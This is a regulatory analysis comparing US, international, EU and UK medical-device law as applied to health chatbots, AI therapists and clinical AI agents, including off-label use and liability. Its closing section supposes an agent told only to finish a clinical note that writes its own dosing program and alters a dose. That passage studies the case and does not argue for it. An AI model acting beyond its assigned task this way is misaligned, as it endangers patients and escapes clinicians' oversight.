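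They concluded that regulators need technical methods for keeping a model's output within its authorised indication, and perhaps a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support. They were unsure how to show that such a broad product was safe and effective. They also noticed a gap in the rules for bystanders. Telling someone to give naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, looks like a device function under the FDA's criteria, yet people without medical training already give it to save lives. A chatbot could therefore become more dangerous if it refused to mention naloxone in order to comply better with the rules.

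### AI therapists

In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee considered products that treat patients through conversation. The agency's background paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), describes growing demand for "AI therapists" and says that generative products can provide "unbounded outputs", meaning that nobody can list every possible output in advance. At the time, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for mental health. Most mental health apps on the market were wellness products that it had not reviewed.

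The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that delivers therapy by prescription to adults with major depressive disorder who are not seeing a therapist. The manufacturer then contemplates a series of expansions:

- selling it without a prescription to people with a diagnosis of depression
- having it diagnose and treat depression in people who have not seen a professional
- extending it to several conditions related to sadness

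The paper also asks how the committee's answers would change if the users were children or adolescents.

On paper, the manufacturer makes each expansion by changing the label, and the FDA can demand new evidence before allowing the change. But the underlying model may need little or no change. A chatbot that can discuss depression with an adult patient can probably also discuss it with a 15-year-old who has never seen a doctor. The prescription requirement helps keep that teenager from using the first product, but the first expansion would remove that requirement.

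Experts at the meeting wanted the FDA to distinguish prescription products with clinical oversight from those sold directly to consumers, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*. They also asked for a clearer distinction between medical devices and wellness products.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA revised its guidance. It is a separate area of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says the feature can help people understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diets and exercise, and compare insurance. One suggested question is "How's my cholesterol trending?"

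The same page says that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that it supports medical care without replacing it. OpenAI first offered it to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and later made it widely available. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that executives repeated the disclaimer at the wider release, and that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January.

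Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that a disclaimer alone does not keep a chatbot from being a medical device, because the FDA judges the maker's objective intent from all the evidence. They expect people to use OpenAI's product to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish. If OpenAI leaves out safeguards that would prevent this, they argue, that design choice is evidence of intent.

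The argument about disclaimers is right, as WHOOP's experience shows. The argument about missing safeguards is weaker, because it would make nearly any capable chatbot a medical device.

What OpenAI chose to build is better evidence of a medical purpose. It connected the product to medical records, invited questions about personal test results, and evaluated the model against standards written by doctors. More than 260 physicians gave feedback on its answers over two years. This makes the case for a medical purpose considerably stronger than it would be for an ordinary assistant, although some of the work was for safety, and explaining a cholesterol result is not necessarily diagnosing a disease. OpenAI's marketing may strengthen the case further. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI wants your medical records* quotes the company as calling its AI "better than clinician level". WHOOP got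 into trouble partly for using the milder phrase "medical-grade".

The FDA's public statements suggest different answers. Under its guidance, software that recommends diagnoses or treatments to patients is a device. But on 6 January, the day before the launch, Commissioner Marty Makary said of products that simply provide information, "like ChatGPT or Google", that "we're not going to outrun that lion". Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reports that he wanted to promote such products while guarding against major safety concerns.

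Makary was talking about chatbots in general, and a television interview is not agency policy. He had left the FDA by July, when the acting commissioner said that certain policies Makary had published in medical journals were not official either (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). According to Covington, the August discussion paper does not say which generative AI functions are devices.

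### Should general chatbots need authorisation?

Martin and Peile think the FDA should be required to act against ChatGPT Health. They worry most about false reassurance, where a chatbot tells someone with a serious illness that nothing is wrong. They think people with little money are especially at risk, because they have the most reason to accept an answer that saves them a doctor's bill. The Next Web reports on a similar allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care for a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism.

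One reply, suggested by Makary's comparison with Google, is that people have long looked up symptoms online and the FDA does not try to shut down a search engine over an inaccurate result. But a search engine mostly shows everyone the same pages. The Petrie-Flom Center distinguishes health websites from chatbots that tailor answers to a person's own records, which makes the answers look like medical judgments about that person. Requiring authorisation would also differ from shutting a product down over one mistake, because the FDA authorises devices that sometimes make errors if the evidence shows that the benefits outweigh the risks.

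A better argument against authorisation is that many people have no doctor to ask. In STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, clinical safety researchers call themselves cautiously enthusiastic because patients could soon get better health advice at little or no cost. If authorisation took years, or made companies block medical questions, some people would get worse advice or none. But people without a doctor are the least likely to have anyone check what a chatbot tells them. The article also warns that medicine is unprepared for chatbots and agents that operate autonomously.

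Another objection to regulation is practical. A company would have to show that its chatbot works, but people can ask it about any disease. The FDA says that testing every conceivable input would be unreasonable. Supporters of regulation can reply that medical schools don't test students on every possible patient either, and that regulators could test a sample of important tasks. That may be feasible, but the FDA would then be authorising a broad competence, whereas it usually reviews narrow indications.

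The case for authorisation seems strongest for a product like ChatGPT Health, a dedicated service built around personal medical data. Requiring it for every chatbot that can answer a medical question would be harder to justify and go well beyond intended use as courts have understood it. But regulating only the dedicated service could discourage companies from adding safeguards. OpenAI says that the service has extra privacy protections and that doctors helped shape its answers. If those features brought it under device law while the ordinary chatbot stayed outside, a company could avoid regulation by removing the health section and letting people ask the same questions in the main window.

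## How do the international, EU and UK frameworks tie purpose to risk?

The international, EU and UK frameworks use a product's stated purpose to judge how much harm it could do, and so how strictly regulators should treat it. In general, software goes into a higher risk class if the patient is sicker or if a medical decision depends more heavily on the output. If a maker leaves a use out of the stated purpose, that use is usually left out of the risk calculation too.

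### The international risk table

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of regulators, including the FDA, that writes common guidance. Its documents are not binding, but national authorities often borrow from them. In its risk framework for software as a medical device, IMDRF (2014) described four categories, from I for the lowest impact to IV for the highest. The category depends on the seriousness of the patient's condition and on what the software contributes to decisions about it:

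| Patient's condition | Informs clinical management | Drives clinical management | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Software informs clinical management if its output will not trigger any action soon, for example when it lists the treatment options for a disease. It drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, for example by detecting early signs of disease or helping a doctor reach a diagnosis. It treats or diagnoses if someone will act on its output immediately or in the near term, or if it controls a device that delivers therapy.

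A condition is critical if quick or accurate action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. Serious conditions progress at a moderate pace, are often curable, and normally leave enough time to notice a bad recommendation. Non-serious conditions change slowly and need only minor treatment. The IMDRF also treats a serious condition as critical if lay people will use the software for it without a specialist's support.

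For example, a program that analyses brain scans to guide acute stroke treatment is in Category IV, while a phone app that listens for interrupted breathing and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper is in Category III.

The definitions still leave room for argument. The IMDRF also puts a sound therapy program for tinnitus in Category III, although it says that minor treatment is useful for this condition. By the IMDRF's own definitions, tinnitus then sounds more like a non-serious condition, which would put the program in Category II.

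If a maker's statement covers several situations, the software goes into the highest category that applies. A chatbot sold for diagnosing any illness would be in Category IV because that includes strokes and meningitis, even if most people asked it about colds. If the maker sold the same chatbot only for diagnosing mild acne, it would be in Category II even though it could still recognise a stroke, because the category depends on the maker's statement.

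The underlying technology doesn't affect the category either. A fixed formula and a language model with the same stated purpose belong in the same category, although the language model may produce outputs nobody anticipated. The IMDRF expected makers to address such differences when managing risk.

### What N81 adds

In January 2025 the IMDRF published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, known as N81, to supplement the 2014 table. N81 lists what a maker should describe before anyone chooses a class, but it does not classify products itself. It also covers software inside hardware devices, which the 2014 framework left out.

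N81 includes a template for an intended use statement. The maker fills in the medical purpose, disease, patients, users, setting and contraindications, as well as the software's inputs and outputs and how they fit into clinical work. For example, a maker might write that its software measures lung tumours on adults' CT scans, and that hospital radiologists check each measurement before planning treatment.

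The IMDRF advises makers to be specific and avoid open-ended language. The maker of the tumour program can do this easily, but the maker of a general assistant would have to write "any" in nearly every blank or describe a much narrower product than the one it sells.

According to N81, two identical products are distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. A symptom checker for emergency nurses and the same program for parents at home would count as two devices. The distinction makes sense because parents are less likely than nurses to spot a mistake, and it applies the tongue depressor principle to software.

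The document also describes how independently software can act:

- Non-autonomous software gives a user something to consider before deciding.
- Supervised software can affect care without anyone approving each output, but a user can intervene or stop it.
- Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only in certain cases. It might clear normal scans by itself and send abnormal ones to a clinician.
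- Autonomous software affects care without any user intervention.

This helps describe agents, because an agent that drafts a prescription for a doctor differs greatly from one that sends the prescription to the pharmacy. The 2014 table reflects this difference only indirectly, through how soon someone will act on the output.

N81 also covers who controls changes to the software. This may be the manufacturer, the user or the software itself, which might collect data and retrain without outside control. A change may apply to a whole country, one clinic or a single patient. This is the closest the document comes to addressing self-expansion, but it treats such changes as part of how the manufacturer intends the device to change. An agent's manufacturer could declare in advance that the agent writes its own tools, but couldn't say what each tool would do.

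Two pieces of advice on risk are particularly relevant to language models. Makers should categorise risk before considering safeguards, so adding a filter for dangerous answers would not put a product in a lower category. Because experts have no agreed way to estimate how often software will fail, N81 suggests assuming that it will fail, then estimating how likely the failure is to hurt someone. For a chatbot, this means asking what a patient would do after getting a wrong answer.

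### How the EU defines intended purpose

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical evidence). A disclaimer in the instructions therefore does little to limit the intended purpose if the advertising contradicts it.

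The EU definition counts only what the manufacturer has said or written. It is narrower than the American rule, which also lets the FDA consider a product's design, how the manufacturer distributes it and what the manufacturer knows about its use.

The regulation's preamble adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. A hospital's spreadsheet program is one example. The preamble predates today's chatbots, but it gives their makers a good argument that a general assistant falls outside device law.

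The EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion about capability under an earlier law. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), Brain Products complained that BioSemi was selling a system for recording brain activity without certifying it as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The court held that a product for investigating how the body works is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The system's ability to record brain signals did not make it a medical device, even though doctors use such signals in diagnosis.

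In *Snitem* (2017), the court considered software that helps hospital doctors prescribe drugs. It held that a function is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. Other functions in the same program need not be devices. As in the United States, regulation can therefore cover only part of a product.

To decide whether software qualifies as a medical device, makers rely on the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG)'s *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). The MDCG represents the EU's member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. The guidance excludes software that only stores, archives or transmits data, or performs a simple search. Software is a device if it does more than that with the data, for a medical purpose and for the benefit of individual patients.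 A program that finds every record containing the word "fever" would probably be excluded, but one that examines the same records for signs of sepsis would be a device.

The MDCG's June 2025 update to this guidance clarified that the scope includes AI but made no substantive changes, according to *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (Sobande, 2025).

### Rule 11

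Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software is at least Class IIa if its maker intends it to provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software for monitoring the body is Class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is Class I.

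Read literally, this would put a great deal of software in Class III, since a mistake in diagnosing almost any major disease could kill someone. The MDCG's guidance softens the rule by also considering how much the decision depends on the software. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs, notes that this approach follows the IMDRF. The resulting EU classes are:

| Patient's condition | Informs clinical management | Drives clinical management | Treats or diagnoses |
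|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The main difference from the IMDRF table is that the IMDRF's two lowest categories both become Class IIa, which requires a notified body to check the maker's work. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz says that virtually no medical device software is in Class I under the current rule, and that critics have attacked the rule heavily. The rule also gives a company with a fairly harmless app a strong reason to avoid stating a medical purpose.

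Rule 11 may soon change. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a broad revision of EU device law that includes the rule. According to a speaker quoted by RAPS, one aim is to match software's class more closely to its clinical risk and avoid classifying it needlessly high.

Lawyers disagree about whether the new wording would put significantly more software in Class I. A&O Shearman thinks it could, but Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and says they largely confirm that almost all device software is at least Class IIa. If specialists read the draft so differently, companies will probably have trouble interpreting it too.

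The proposal would also let notified bodies issue certificates with no expiry date, according to Gleiss Lutz. Certificates now last at most five years. Notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews, which would matter more for software that changes often.

The European Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December. The same day, TÜV-Verband warned in *Medizinprodukte* that this position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. TÜV-Verband represents German testing companies, some of which are notified bodies,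 so it has a commercial interest in those checks. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

### Purpose and capability in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to medical AI in addition to device law. It defines intended purpose similarly, as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, according to the provider's instructions, promotional materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name.

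The EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI by capability. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into a variety of products. A general-purpose AI system uses such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. A provider can't avoid these definitions by advertising only one use. Model providers also have some duties whatever the purpose of the final product.

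Under the Act's product rules, however, an AI system is "high-risk" if it meets two conditions, regardless of its capability. It must be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product must require an outside body to assess it. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

In practice, AI software in Class IIa or above is high-risk and ordinary Class I software is not. Because Rule 11 puts nearly all medical software in Class IIa or above, nearly all medical AI is high-risk. The label is a little misleading because Class IIa is medium risk under device law. The two laws use different criteria, according to the Act's preamble. If the revision of Rule 11 moved more software into Class I, that software would also stop being high-risk by this route.

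A company's stated purpose affects its duties under both device law and the Act. If it states no medical purpose, its product is not a device, does not need assessment by a notified body and does not become high-risk as a device. The Act also lists uses that are high-risk regardless of device law, such as the triage of emergency patients, but these also depend on the intended purpose. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

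In 2026 the EU postponed these duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, three days after its publication, as the law firm Cooley reports. The new dates are:

| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

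The amendment kept AI-enabled devices in the high-risk group. However, Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission's proposal to revise device law would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. The duties could therefore change again before they start to apply.

### Where the British workshop put the boundary

The UK classifies software under older rules than the EU does. Diagnostic software is generally Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and much of the rest is Class I. According to the MHRA report on the February 2026 workshop, software allows direct diagnosis if it makes a diagnosis independently, if it provides the decisive information for one, or if its maker claims it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. For products used by lay people, even an indicative diagnosis may count.

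The MHRA held the workshop as part of its AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on regulatory problems raised by AI devices. Participants included people from industry, the National Health Service, universities and patient groups. They discussed two products built on large language models. The report is best read as informed opinion about where the law is unclear, since it is not official policy.

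Participants had to decide when TORTUS's note-taker would go from documenting a doctor's decisions to supporting them. This was especially difficult because the industry has no established standards for testing such products.

They also noticed that documentation can be risky. A mistake about an allergy may matter much more than other mistakes in a summary, and closer integration with patient records could make errors more serious. Even a low error rate may affect many patients if the product is widely used. As doctors learn that the notes are usually accurate, they may stop checking them, which the report calls a "reliance bias paradox". This weakens the argument that a note-taker is low-risk because a doctor reviews its work.

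Numan, an online healthcare provider, markets its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool. A second system, Aegis, supports and monitors Nu. Numan wanted to add personalised explanations of customers' blood test results. Participants thought Nu would approach the boundary when it interpreted a person's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or claimed to do so. By that reasoning, ChatGPT Health would be near the same boundary when it explained a user's cholesterol results.

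Participants had a lot of trouble with small differences in wording. For example, they could not tell from the current rules whether telling someone they have low iron counts as a direct diagnosis, or whether only telling them they are anaemic does. They listed words that tend to imply a medical purpose, such as "diagnose", "screen" and "prescribe", but agreed that single words were not enough to establish that purpose without context. They also warned against names like "Clinical Companion" for products with no clinical purpose.

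Participants were inclined to treat "You have this disease" as medical advice but "You may have this disease" as leaving the decision to the user. This test is weak because a company could pass it by having its model add "may" to every answer, and a frightened patient might not notice the difference. It also fits poorly with the MHRA report's explanation that an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a lay person.

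The participants were more convincing on disclaimers. They thought a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" should not keep a model outside device law if it gives people definitive new diagnoses. According to the report, a language model's output does not always follow its maker's intent, particularly without technical limits, so a statement of intent may be a poor guide to what patients will read. Lay users may also not know which uses the maker has tested, so they may not notice when the product goes beyond them.

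Participants concluded that qualification should ultimately depend on what a product does and the risks it poses. This would be a substantial change from current UK law, which determines medical purpose from the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. A test based on function could also cover far too many products, which was the US court's concern in the cigarette case.

The group wanted makers to build in technical limits, but recognised that people may abandon a restricted medical product for a general chatbot that answers everything. Participants therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. The MHRA would have little power to require this under device law if those models are not devices.

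A more modest suggestion was a "Disqualification Statement", in which a company would publish why it thinks its product is not a medical device and how it prevents new medical functions from being added unintentionally. The MHRA could not enforce this for products outside device law, but users and researchers could compare the statement's specific claims with the product's behaviour.

### A note-taker that starts suggesting diagnoses

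Suppose a company sells a program that summarises consultations with family doctors. The doctor checks each note before saving it. The company then adds a panel that lists possible diagnoses nobody mentioned during the consultation, and it advertises the panel as a diagnostic aid. The likely results are:

| Framework | Summarises the consultation | Also suggests diagnoses to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
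| IMDRF | No category if it is only for record-keeping | Category III if it covers critical conditions |
| EU | Possibly not a device | Class IIb if it covers critical conditions, and high-risk under the AI Act |
| UK | Class I, if its maker follows TORTUS | Probably Class IIa |

Under the IMDRF framework, the panel drives clinical management because it helps a doctor reach a diagnosis. Family doctors see conditions ranging from sore throats to meningitis, so the panel belongs in Category III unless the company excludes critical conditions. The company could argue that the panel only informs doctors of their options, which would put it in Category II. That argument is hard to defend if the suggestions are about the patient being seen and the doctor will use them to choose the next test.

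In the EU, it is debatable whether the original program is a medical device. Summarising does more than store or transmit a conversation, because the program decides what to leave out, but keeping records is not obviously a medical purpose. The panel provides information for diagnosis, so a program that includes it is clearly a medical device and at least Class IIa. The MDCG's table puts the program in Class IIb if it covers critical conditions. The company would need a notified body, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply from August 2028.

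In the UK, the company would be claiming to support a clinician's diagnostic work, which is one of the MHRA report's tests for direct diagnosis. A program that began in Class I would probably move to Class IIa, and an approved body would have to assess it.

If the program sent its suggestions to patients instead, the IMDRF would treat serious conditions as critical unless a specialist supported the patient. The UK might count even a tentative diagnosis as direct. Rule 11 does not mention who the user is, but a patient's inability to catch mistakes could affect how much harm a bad decision does.

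These answers assume that the company chose to add the panel. Suppose instead that the company changed nothing, but the model began adding diagnoses to the notes. The IMDRF category would stay the same because the company's statement had not changed. In the EU and the UK, the program's purpose would still be to summarise consultations, and the diagnoses would be errors. If the program was already a device, the company would have to deal with them under its safety duties. Otherwise, those duties would not apply, even though doctors were now reading the same suggestions that would have put the panel in a higher class.

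The company might also discover the behaviour and leave it in place because doctors liked it. In the United States, the FDA could use the company's knowledge as evidence of a new intended use, at least if the program was not already an authorised device. The EU definition does not include knowledge, so an authority would have to look for a change in what the company said about the program. That change could come from a sales representative who showed the diagnoses to a hospital as a selling point.

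## What happens when a device is used outside its label?

In the United States, a doctor may generally use a lawfully marketed device for something its label does not cover, but the maker may not promote that use. This compromise assumes that a licensed person chooses the unlisted use for a particular patient and is responsible for the result. The assumption is reasonable for most doctors. It doesn't hold when a patient consults a chatbot, and it may fail completely when an agent takes on a new task by itself.

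### What doctors may do and makers may not

Federal device law does not limit a health care practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer "any legally marketed device" for any disease, provided the practitioner has a legitimate professional relationship with the patient (21 U.S.C. 396, *Practice of medicine*, 2024). The same section preserves the FDA's power to restrict a device's sale, distribution or labelling, and leaves in place the existing ban on promoting unapproved uses (OpenJurist, *21 USC 396*).

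Doctors may turn to off-label use most often when a patient has no proven treatment or has exhausted the approved ones, according to the FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025). But evidence that a product works for one purpose doesn't guarantee it works for another, and a patient who gets an ineffective treatment may miss an effective one. The FDA also wants to preserve companies' incentive to test new uses, which they might lose if they could advertise those uses untested.

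The FDA banned electric shock devices for treating self-injury and aggression but left similar devices lawful for other purposes, such as helping people stop smoking. In 2021 a federal appeals court read section 396 broadly and struck down the ban because it interfered with practitioners' choice of how to use a device. Congress responded in 2022 by allowing the FDA to ban a device for a particular use, including an off-label one, if that use is dangerous enough.

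The restriction on makers works indirectly. A company that promotes an off-label use creates evidence that it intends that use, so it may be selling the device without the authorisation or labelling the use requires. Klasmeier (2023) writes in *FDA Medical Communications and Intended Use* that even without promotion, widespread off-label use can attract prosecutors' attention, because they may suspect the company of encouraging it.

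Three court decisions show how the First Amendment limits this approach:

- In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. The decision treated such marketing as protected speech.
- In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), an appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of a sales representative who had promoted a narcolepsy drug for unapproved uses. The majority held that the government could not prosecute him for truthful speech about lawful off-label use.
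- In *United States v. Facteau* (2023), the sinus balloon case, an appeals court in Boston allowed prosecutors to use the company's speech as evidence of what it intended.

The last two decisions are compatible because *Caronia* concerned punishing the speech itself. The distinction is narrow in practice, and a company's lawyers could reasonably be nervous about relying on it.

Under FDA guidance issued in January 2025, a company may send doctors a journal article, clinical guideline or textbook chapter about an unapproved use of its authorised product, with certain disclosures. If the material is truthful and scientifically sound, the FDA does not intend to treat sending it as sufficient evidence of a new intended use, even if the company also knows that doctors are using the product that way. When the FDA issued the guidance, it marked it "not for current implementation" because parts were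 still awaiting a federal paperwork review.

The policy covers communications to health care providers, so a company could not rely on it when writing to patients. It is also unclear how the policy would apply to a product that can talk. If a doctor asks an authorised chatbot whether it can assess children, and it says yes, a prosecutor might treat the answer as a statement by the company, while the company would presumably argue that it was a malfunction.

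Supplying a product can raise the same suspicion as talking about it. Gonzalez and Agostinelli (2022) argue in *The FDA's "Intended Use" Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* that companies should be free to meet market demand for off-label uses. A stent manufacturer might meet that demand by making more stents. A company that hosts an AI model on its own servers may only have to keep it available, and may be able to see from users' requests exactly what they are doing with it.

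### When the FDA can require a warning

Although 510(k) reviewers must go by the proposed labelling, section 513(i)(1)(E) of the device statute gives the FDA a limited way to respond if they suspect that people will use the device for something else. The agency may require a warning on the label if two conditions hold:

1. There is a reasonable likelihood that people will use the device for an intended use that the proposed labelling does not identify.
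2. That use could cause harm.

The FDA's *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices* (2002) explains what happens when a reviewer notices, from a device's design or from published literature, that it seems to have another use. The reviewer first resolves every other problem with the application, then refers the concern to the office director, who cannot delegate the decision. If the director thinks both conditions hold, the FDA discusses the concern with the company by telephone or in a meeting.

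The company may persuade the director that there is no problem, or redesign the device to address it. Otherwise, within 10 days of the consultation, the director issues a letter that clears the device "with limitations". The clearance is valid only if the label includes those limitations, for example among the contraindications. The company needs a new 510(k) to change or remove them, and later devices substantially equivalent to this one should have the same limitations.

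For the program that measures tumours in adults, the director might require a warning that its accuracy in children is unknown. That would help a radiologist considering using it on a child.

The FDA expected such concerns to arise only in "rare instances". But a device that is built on a general-purpose model and lets users type anything would probably meet both conditions almost every time. Somebody will ask it about a disease the label leaves out, and a wrong answer could hurt them. If reviewers applied the provision literally, it would become a standard step in reviewing these devices.

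This procedure is one of the few parts of US device law that let the FDA respond to what people will probably do with a product, whatever its maker says. But its remedy is weak, because the procedure ends in clearance, with or without a warning, and the FDA cannot demand evidence that the device works for the other use. A warning works only if somebody reads it and acts on it. A company could copy the warning into its model's instructions, but Weissman and colleagues found that written instructions did not keep GPT-4 from giving device-like advice in emergencies. The procedure also does not cover chatbots whose makers never apply for clearance.

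### The duty to plan for misuse

EU law puts more of the burden on the maker. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a maker must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended use. It must first reduce the risks as far as possible through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms where appropriate, and finally provide warnings and, where appropriate, training for users. The maker of the tumour program might therefore design it to read the patient's age from the scan file and block the measurement if the patient is a child. Under the American procedure, a company can redesign its device or rely on a label instead.

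The difference is smaller in practice. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, also calls for an analysis of foreseeable misuse, and the FDA recognises it. Many American makers follow it, partly because they sell the same products in Europe.

The EU AI Act defines foreseeable misuse more broadly, to include misuse that results from an AI system's interaction with other systems, including other AI. For example, the maker of a high-risk triage tool might have to consider what happens if a hospital's scheduling agent starts using the tool's scores to decide which appointments to cancel.

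Predicting misuse is fairly straightforward if a product can do only a few things. The maker of a general-purpose product can predict that people will ask it about every disease, but this doesn't help much in deciding what to test. A maker that looks only for misuse could also overlook a hazard, because an agent may do something its maker never intended even when a doctor uses it exactly as instructed. The maker would have to treat the agent's behaviour as a possible malfunction as well.

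### Off-label use of AI devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices does not show how often doctors use them off-label. Surveys of AI use don't establish this either. A 2026 American Medical Association survey found that the average physician uses AI for 2.3 purposes, according to HIT Consultant (2026), but some of these are probably administrative tasks that no device label would cover.

Better monitoring could help detect off-label use. In a December 2025 letter, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked the FDA for risk-based standards for evaluating AI devices after hospitals start using them. It wanted the standards to apply to vendors and developers. Such evaluations would reveal off-label use only if they recorded which patients a device was used on and why, as well as its accuracy.

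Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, argues that doctors may be unable to make an informed decision about using an AI device off-label, because they are not AI specialists and often nobody outside the developer can tell how the software reached its result. The data available for training medical AI also tend to come from a less varied group of people than the patients who need care.

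The difficulty of noticing errors is a good reason to distinguish AI from drugs. A doctor considering an unapproved use of a drug can draw on knowledge of how the drug affects the body, and can watch the patient for side effects. A program that measures tumours may give a precise measurement for a child even if it has never processed a child's scan, and the radiologist could not tell from the number that it was wrong. The argument is weaker for results that a doctor can easily check, such as a measurement that takes a minute to repeat by hand.

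Davis criticises the FDA for relying on non-binding guidance and for not considering off-label use of AI devices, and proposes combining binding FDA rules, cooperation with the Federal Trade Commission, state regulation and private regulation. State medical boards could be especially useful because they license and can discipline doctors, while section 396 prevents the FDA from interfering in doctors' decisions about individual patients. Binding rules would be slow to make, though. The FDA took six years to revise a few sentences of its intended use rule.

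The FDA could also require anyone who buys or licenses a generative AI device to complete training in its use, according to Medmarc's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an insurer's summary of the agency's August 2026 discussion paper. Training could help doctors recognise when they were using a device outside its label, but it would not help someone using an ordinary chatbot at home.

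### When a doctor chooses

Suppose a radiologist runs the adult tumour program on a 12-year-old's scan because no children's version exists. The radiologist knows the patient's history, can measure the tumour by hand and can explain the uncertainty to the parents. A medical board can take away the radiologist's licence, and the family can sue for malpractice. Section 396 assumes that devices are used outside their labels under conditions close to these.

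The comparison is weaker if the hospital sets the program to process every child's scan automatically. An administrator or committee then makes the choice before seeing any of the patients. Each radiologist may still be legally responsible for the reading, but nobody has considered whether the unlisted use is appropriate for each child.

If the measurement is wrong and the child is harmed, a court would usually ask whether the radiologist acted as a reasonable doctor would. Off-label use is not negligent in itself. The law professor David Simon told Medical Economics (2025) that it will matter whether the FDA regulates the tool, how it came to market and how many other doctors use it. The hospital may also be liable for how it introduced the tool, and the maker for a defect, an inadequate warning or improper promotion.

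How a device reached the market can also affect lawsuits against its maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a device's maker from many claims under state law. Makers of 510(k) devices, which include nearly all authorised AI devices, generally lack that protection.

### When a patient chooses

Suppose the child's mother pastes the radiology report into a general chatbot and asks whether the tumour is dangerous. She is choosing a use for a particular patient, and she probably cares about the answer more than anyone. But she may not be able to tell whether the answer is good, and no professional has agreed to take responsibility for it.

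Section 396 does not apply to her choice because she is not a practitioner. She doesn't need its protection, since device law mainly restricts companies rather than the people who use their products. If the chatbot is not a device, its maker has no duty under device law to test this use or report harm from it.

Physicians in the AMA survey supported patients using AI for general health and basic medication questions, but nearly half strongly opposed patients using it to interpret pathology or radiology results, HIT Consultant reports. Their concern is understandable, although some patients would otherwise wait days for anyone to explain their results.

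If the chatbot wrongly reassures the mother and she delays treatment, she could sue its maker for defective design or negligence. The maker would cite its disclaimer and her decision not to call a doctor. She would have to show that the chatbot caused the delay and that an earlier visit would have made a difference. Until a court accepts such a claim, the family bears the loss. A patient has less expertise than a doctor and fewer people to hold responsible.

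### When the agent chooses

In the earlier example, a doctor asked an agent only to finish a clinical note, but it wrote its own dosing program and put a changed dose in the draft. If the doctor notices the change, checks the calculation and signs the note, a licensed person has in effect adopted the unlisted use, and the usual rules work fairly well.

If the doctor signs without noticing, a court may still treat the signature as the doctor's decision. That would preserve the form of the compromise, even though the doctor never considered whether to use the product for dosing. If the agent can send the prescription to the pharmacy itself, there may be no signature. The agent can't plausibly count as a health care practitioner under section 396. It has no licence and no money to pay damages, so a patient would have to find a person or company to sue.

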